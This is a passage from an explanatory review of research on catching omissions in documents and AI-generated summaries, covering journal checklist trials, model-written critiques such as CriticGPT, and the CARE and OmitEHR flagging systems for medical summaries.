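Part of that fall comes from the way they calculated it. They divided the requests on published manuscripts by the number of items in all the manuscripts, including the rejected ones. Dividing by the items in published manuscripts alone gives a different result:

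| Published manuscripts only | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that a reviewer asked about | 20.5% | 13.0% | 7.6 |
| Items that a reviewer asked about and the article reported adequately | 11.5% | 6.9% | 4.6 |

Unmet requests therefore partly explain why published articles did not improve, but rejections do not. The remaining gain of 4.6 points falls within the confidence intervals of both original trials, so the reminder may have had a small effect. Those trials were designed to detect a gain of at least one item in ten.

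Most of the problem seems to be that reviewers raised too few omissions, even with a list in front of them. Reviewers with the reminder asked about 21.4% of the ten items, yet 53.9% of the items were still inadequate in the published protocols. Under this strict standard, an item with several parts was adequate only if every part was there. When the researchers counted each part separately, about 30% were inadequate and reviewers had asked about 10%.

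The reminder also led more reviewers to write that the manuscript reported all the items adequately (14.3% of manuscripts with the reminder, 4.5% without it). Given how many items were still inadequately reported at publication, some of these reviewers were probably wrong, and an editor could easily take such a statement as a reason not to check.

Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are unpaid and often busy, may not want another task. They also point out that reviewers are not necessarily better than authors at applying the guidelines. The reminder came in a separate email, which some reviewers may not have noticed. In the reminder group that Ramirez's team studied, 7% of reviewers had finished their reviews before the journal could send the reminder.

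Help for authors has done no better. Hopewell and colleagues found in 2016 that a writing tool based on CONSORT did not make published articles more complete. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (2025), Struthers, Harwood and colleagues built the guideline items into templates, because users had suggested that the usual checklist format did not encourage authors to use the guidelines throughout the writing. They found no reliable evidence that the templates helped.

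By contrast, two trials found a strong improvement in reporting when journals added an expert who persistently checked the manuscript against the guidelines. In one, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight items and sent the authors specific requests. The trial included only 24 manuscripts, half in the comparison group. The expert used much the same kind of list as the reviewers in the reminder trials, but checking manuscripts against it was the expert's whole task, and the requests went to the authors separately from the other comments.

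### Why the results differ

A checklist is most useful when it names the missing item. The journal reminders did, and reviewers raised about 60% more items as a result. But a checklist meant for every document of a certain type can name only what such documents usually contain. A checklist for trial summaries would probably include the excluded patients, and therefore the heart caveat, but not the refrigerator failure that removed one hospital's results. A reviewer could find some omissions like the refrigerator failure by comparing the number of patients who joined the trial with the number in the final analysis and asking what happened to the rest.

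Reviewers also need enough knowledge to answer the question. The developer who thought MD5 was a good choice answered the right question incorrectly. Presence checks on AI notes are easier, because the doctor only has to see whether the note gives an allergy status. But a note can pass this check and still be wrong, like the one in the scribe audit that recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible.

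Checklist length did not appear to matter much in these trials. Cutting the security checklist from 22 items to seven made no significant difference, and the journal reminder had only ten. The time a checklist takes could matter more in a clinic. At 15 seconds an item, 22 items would take five and a half minutes, which may be longer than a doctor would otherwise spend on the note.

How reviewers use the list probably matters more. In the security experiment, the software warned reviewers about unanswered questions, but a few still read the list only after finishing their review or did not consider it. Ticking a box takes less effort than looking for the item. In the scenario method, each reader had a separate responsibility and had to work something out before answering, which made the work harder to skip. The AI judge that answered separately for each fact also did better than the one that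 gave a single score using the same list.

There is little evidence on whether a checklist makes reviewers less likely to notice errors that are not on it. In the security experiment, both flaws were on both checklists, and the journal trials measured only the ten items in the email, so neither could have detected this effect. Porter, Votta and Basili looked for it and found no loss, but they tested procedures, and the three people on each team followed different ones. A doctor working alone with one list might stop looking for errors after the last item. Researchers could test this by planting some omissions that the list covers and some that it doesn't, then comparing how many of each kind reviewers find with and without the list.

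### Asking the AI system or the reader what is missing

A completeness prompt is an instruction to an AI system or its reader to consider what a draft lacks. Researchers tested several kinds in 2025 and 2026, mostly on AI systems, as earlier sections describe. General requests helped little, and asking for a summary without inaccuracies made most models' conclusions broader. Specific requests helped more, such as naming a security weakness to avoid or telling an AI reviewer to look for each fact in turn. But naming the weakness helped much less in large projects, and it is of little use to a reader who hasn't already thought of what might be missing.

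Asking the AI system to list what it left out avoids that problem. A doctor with the zelprimide summary could write:

> List the conditions, limits and findings in the trial report that your summary leaves out. Start with what matters most to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, and give the page number for each.

If the reply mentions the excluded heart patients, the doctor can turn to the page and check, which is much easier than finding the caveat unaided. However, there seems to be no published trial of whether such a list helps people catch more omissions, and there are reasons to expect mixed results.

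The reply has to be selective too. If the report contains 300 statements and the summary includes 20, a complete list of omissions would have 280 entries and be nearly as long as the report. The model therefore has to judge again which facts matter, and the same misjudgement could remove the heart caveat a second time. The new request does include the fact that the reader is deciding whether to prescribe, which the first one may have lacked. Stating that purpose when asking for the summary might prevent some of the omissions.

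It may also matter whether the model can see its own summary. A model asked what it left out can see its summary and may look for facts related to what is already there. In the fact-by-fact method, the model that lists the facts does not see the summary. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches directly.

Without a source, the model has nothing to compare the draft with. A lawyer who asks which cases a brief omits will get whatever other cases the model produces, some of which may be invented. The answer-key experiments suggest that asking repeatedly wouldn't solve this.

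Prompts can also go to the reader. The label "Verify" had no effect in the flight experiment, so a standing notice that a summary may be incomplete would probably do little. If the availability explanation of the fault-tree results is right, it might help doctors to spend a minute writing down what they expect a summary to cover before they open it, but there seems to be no published test of this with AI drafts. Readers who also ask the model what it left out would do better to write their own list first, because a list of five omissions could, like a fault tree with missing branches, lead them to assume that there isn't a sixth.

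## Trials of showing reviewers what may be missing

Unlike a general checklist, software that compares a draft with its source can show the specific item that is missing, and a person then decides whether it belongs. With the zelprimide summary, for example, the software might highlight the report's sentence about heart disease, and the doctor would only have to recognise that it matters. But AI judges miss many omissions, so the software will too, and some of what it highlights will be wrong. Reviewers therefore have to reject bad suggestions and look for omissions the software missed.

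### Model-written criticisms of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write short criticisms of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the criticism was that the summary omitted that the setting is a video game.

In the experiment, people read a summary and wrote as many criticisms of it as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Those with help produced about 50% more. Criticisms about missing content increased the most, and those about accuracy rose modestly. However, most of the model's criticisms were about missing content, so the larger increase there may only reflect which criticisms people were shown. Nobody knew how many omissions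 and mistakes the summaries contained, so the result doesn't show which kind people had been missing more often.

Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted in each. People found 45% of these flaws with help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without it. The extra criticisms were therefore about as sound as the others, though most concerned minor problems.

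McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did something similar for code. Their model, CriticGPT, commented on programs written by ChatGPT, to which contractors had often added subtle bugs. Experienced contractors then reviewed programs, either from scratch or starting from CriticGPT's comments. Those who started from the comments wrote more comprehensive reviews, meaning reviews that left out no clear and severe problem. They also reported more nonexistent bugs than contractors working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT.

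The main results count all bugs together, so they don't show whether CriticGPT helped more with missing code or faulty code. CriticGPT's format probably suits faulty code better, because each comment has to quote a passage from the program. In the paper's example, a program should open files only from one folder, and CriticGPT quotes the line containing a check that an attacker could get around. A missing check has no line to quote, so on the invoice page CriticGPT would have had to attach its comment to a correct line, such as the one that looks up the invoice.

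### How CARE decides what to flag

CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built for medical summaries, marks sentences in the source that are probably important and probably missing from the summary. It works in four steps:

1. An AI model, GPT-5-mini, rates the importance of each source sentence five times (essential, relevant or not relevant). It also rates five times whether the summary covers the sentence (covered, partly covered or omitted).
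2. The system converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages them. This gives each sentence an importance score and an absence score, which is 1 minus the coverage score.
3. It flags a sentence if the importance score is at least *τ* and the absence score is at least *γ*.
4. The reviewer sees the flagged source sentences in blue. A separate check marks unsupported sentences in the summary in red.

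Suppose the heart caveat is rated "essential" four times and "relevant" once, and "omitted" four times and "partly covered" once. Both its scores are then 0.9, so almost any thresholds would flag it.

Bedi and colleagues choose the thresholds using documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, has already labelled the omissions. For each document, they calculate:

L = omissions not flagged ÷ all omissions in the document

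If five important facts are missing from a summary and the system flags four of them, L is 20%. The target is an average L of at most 15% over all documents of that kind, with 95% confidence that the chosen thresholds meet it.

A team has to choose the two thresholds together. If it sets *τ* so that importance alone leaves 10% of omissions unflagged, adding the second condition afterwards can only remove flags, including correct ones. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the average share of unflagged omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the type of text.

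They therefore test pairs of thresholds from a grid of 441, starting with the lowest, which flag nearly everything. They stop at the first pair that a statistical test doesn't confirm as meeting the target, then use the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. This takes at least 19 labelled documents. With only 18, a pair that just missed the target could still leave nothing unflagged with a probability of up to 0.85¹⁸, or 5.4%, which is above the 5% allowed.

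On documents not used to choose the thresholds, the average share of unflagged omissions was between 2.0% and 10.4%. This average is a poor guide to a particular patient's summary. Among long documents, between 56% and 94% still had at least one unflagged omission.

### The trial with three clinicians

Bedi and colleagues ran a small trial, which they call preliminary, to test whether the flags help reviewers. Three clinicians, who also co-wrote the paper, each reviewed 25 AI summaries of consultations or hospital stays. Of the 75 reviews, 37 were randomly assigned to have flags and 38 to have none. The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary, and edited it.

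| Share of omissions, as GPT-5 labelled them | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by CARE | None | 56.7% |
| Highlighted by the clinician but not flagged | Not applicable | 22.3% |

The reviews took about 11 minutes with or without flags.

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves. The other 18.7 points, a third of all the omissions CARE flagged, were marked in blue but not highlighted by the clinician. Some clinicians may have seen no reason to highlight a sentence that was already marked, and others may have disagreed that it was important. The trial did not record whether they accepted or rejected each flag.

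The clinicians' own detection is the better measure of what they noticed. It rose by 9.9 points with flags, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08 in a test that looked only for improvement). The differences between clinicians were much larger than the effect of the flags. Without flags, the three clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20% of omissions, and with flags they found 71%, 76% and 33%.

The flags made no measurable difference to the edited summaries. GPT-5 checked 70 of them and found that editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. No clinician scored the edited summaries, so this check could have missed a difference in quality. Still, a patient benefits only if the missing fact gets into the summary or changes what the doctor does, and the trial provides no evidence that flags made either more likely.

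In the reviews without flags, clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences and highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. These similar percentages are weak evidence that the clinicians noticed both equally well, because someone who rewrites a whole summary changes its unsupported sentences without necessarily noticing them, and one of the clinicians reported rewriting most summaries from scratch.

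### Using a model's labels as the truth

All the omission percentages in the trial depend on GPT-5's labels for what the summary should have included. Clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and GPT-5 had labelled only 15.2% of these as omissions. Either the clinicians highlighted generously, perhaps including sentences that gave context, or GPT-5's standard was narrower. If that standard was too narrow, the trial measured how far clinicians agreed with GPT-5 rather than how many important omissions they noticed.

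GPT-5's labels agreed fairly well with those of the two clinicians who checked them, but whether CARE met its target could still depend on who did the labelling. Bedi and colleagues applied their thresholds to 15 consultations that these clinicians had labelled sentence by sentence. By GPT-5's labels, CARE left 3.3% of omissions unflagged, compared with 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. Only the last exceeds the 15% target. Fifteen consultations are too few for a firm estimate.

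GPT-5, which labels the omissions, and GPT-5-mini, which looks for them, are also closely related. If both treat an important fact as trivial, GPT-5 won't label its absence as an omission and GPT-5-mini won't flag it, so CARE's error rate will look lower than it is. A hospital could avoid this problem by having its own clinicians label the documents used to set the thresholds, though this would take some of their time.

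### When most of the source is flagged

Meeting the target on long documents takes a very large number of flags.

| Text | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 26.4% |
| Consultations | 29.3% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 62.0% |
| Notes for a discharge summary | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 72.2% |

For the discharge notes, that is an average of 236 sentences out of 359, so a doctor who reads them all has read most of the record, and the summary has saved little time. About 19% of the flagged sentences in these notes repeat something already flagged.

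There are many flags because the thresholds are low. In one set that Bedi and colleagues give for consultations, *τ* is 0.15 and *γ* is 0.05. Two ratings of "relevant" out of five are enough to pass the first threshold, and one rating of "partly covered" is enough to pass the second. Raising the thresholds would produce fewer flags but miss more omissions.

Most of CARE's flags are also wrong. In a sample of hospital records, GPT-5 labelled about 15% of the source sentences as omissions. If CARE finds 90% of those omissions while flagging 62% of all sentences, about 22% of its flags mark a real omission. In the trial, the share was 17.7%.

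The trial used an earlier version of the system, which showed clinicians about 25 flags per review. The published settings would have produced an average of about 47 for the same mix of consultations and hospital stays, and the trial did not test how clinicians cope with that many. The published settings should also catch many more omissions than the 56.7% in the trial, but clinicians might give each flag less attention with nearly twice as many to check.

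### Learning from what doctors used to include

One way to reduce the burden on reviewers is to show them only the most likely omissions. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 hospital stays to train a small model to predict which sentences in a patient's records would be reflected in the doctor's "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the main events of the stay. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a large language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. Sentences the summary doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

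Checking one summary this way cost between $0.03 and $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of asking a large model to rate the importance of every sentence. The cost hardly grows with the length of the record.

Two clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing which system proposed them. A comparison system ranked sentences by GPT-5-mini's importance ratings.

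| Of 250 candidates | OmitEHR | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician confirmed a meaningful omission | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Both clinicians confirmed it | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

At least one clinician confirmed OmitEHR's top-ranked candidate in 48% of summaries, compared with 52% for the other system. OmitEHR did better on lower-ranked candidates.

The gap between 56.4% and 28.4% shows how much depends on judgement. When clinicians rejected one of OmitEHR's candidates, it was usually because they considered it unimportant, not because the summary already covered it. So trained clinicians often disagree even when they are shown a specific sentence and need only decide whether the summary should have included it.

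The percentages may be too high, because every candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its background, and Lin and colleagues included no trivial or already covered sentences as controls. Clinicians who see only suspected errors may accept too many, as may have happened in the scribe audit. The study also did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each patient.

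Another drawback of training on past summaries is that the model learns doctors' habits along with their judgement. If doctors at a hospital seldom mentioned that a patient lived alone, the model would probably rank such sentences low and rarely flag them. Doctors there may overlook the same omissions.

### Whether reviewers stop looking beyond the flags

Flags could make reviewers worse at finding the omissions that the software misses. Students in the flight experiments missed far more unannounced events when they had an automated aid. Similarly, a doctor who sees 25 blue sentences may assume there is no need to look for more.

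The CARE trial comes closest to testing whether flags make reviewers search less, and its result is mildly reassuring. CARE left 43.3% of the omissions unflagged, and clinicians found about half of these (22.3% of all omissions; 22.3 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 51%). Clinicians without flags found 50.4% of all omissions, so there is no sign that the flags had this effect.

That comparison would be misleading if the unflagged omissions were easier to find than the flagged ones. Researchers could check by running CARE on the comparison group's summaries without showing anyone the flags, then comparing how often clinicians with and without flags found the omissions that CARE missed. The three clinicians also knew that the researchers were studying the flags, and as co-authors they may have known how incomplete the flags were. Bedi and colleagues say a larger trial should measure over-reliance, among other things.

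The older OpenAI experiments are less reassuring. People who saw the model's criticisms of a summary adopted about as many of them as unaided people wrote, but their total was only about 50% higher, so they wrote only about half as many criticisms of their own. They may have stopped looking sooner, or the model may already have made the points they would have made. It isn't possible to tell which from the published totals.

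In the code experiment, contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They improved the reviews mainly by removing false bug reports, so the final reviews probably included few bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

The accuracy of the flags may partly explain why these results differ from those of the flight experiments. The students' aid was usually right, so they had good reason to rely on it. More than four out of five of CARE's flags in the trial were wrong by GPT-5's labels, and clinicians who keep rejecting flags have less reason to think the software has done the search for them. If this explanation is right, more accurate flags could make reviewers less likely to look for what the software missed, and a trial with poor flags would underestimate the problem.
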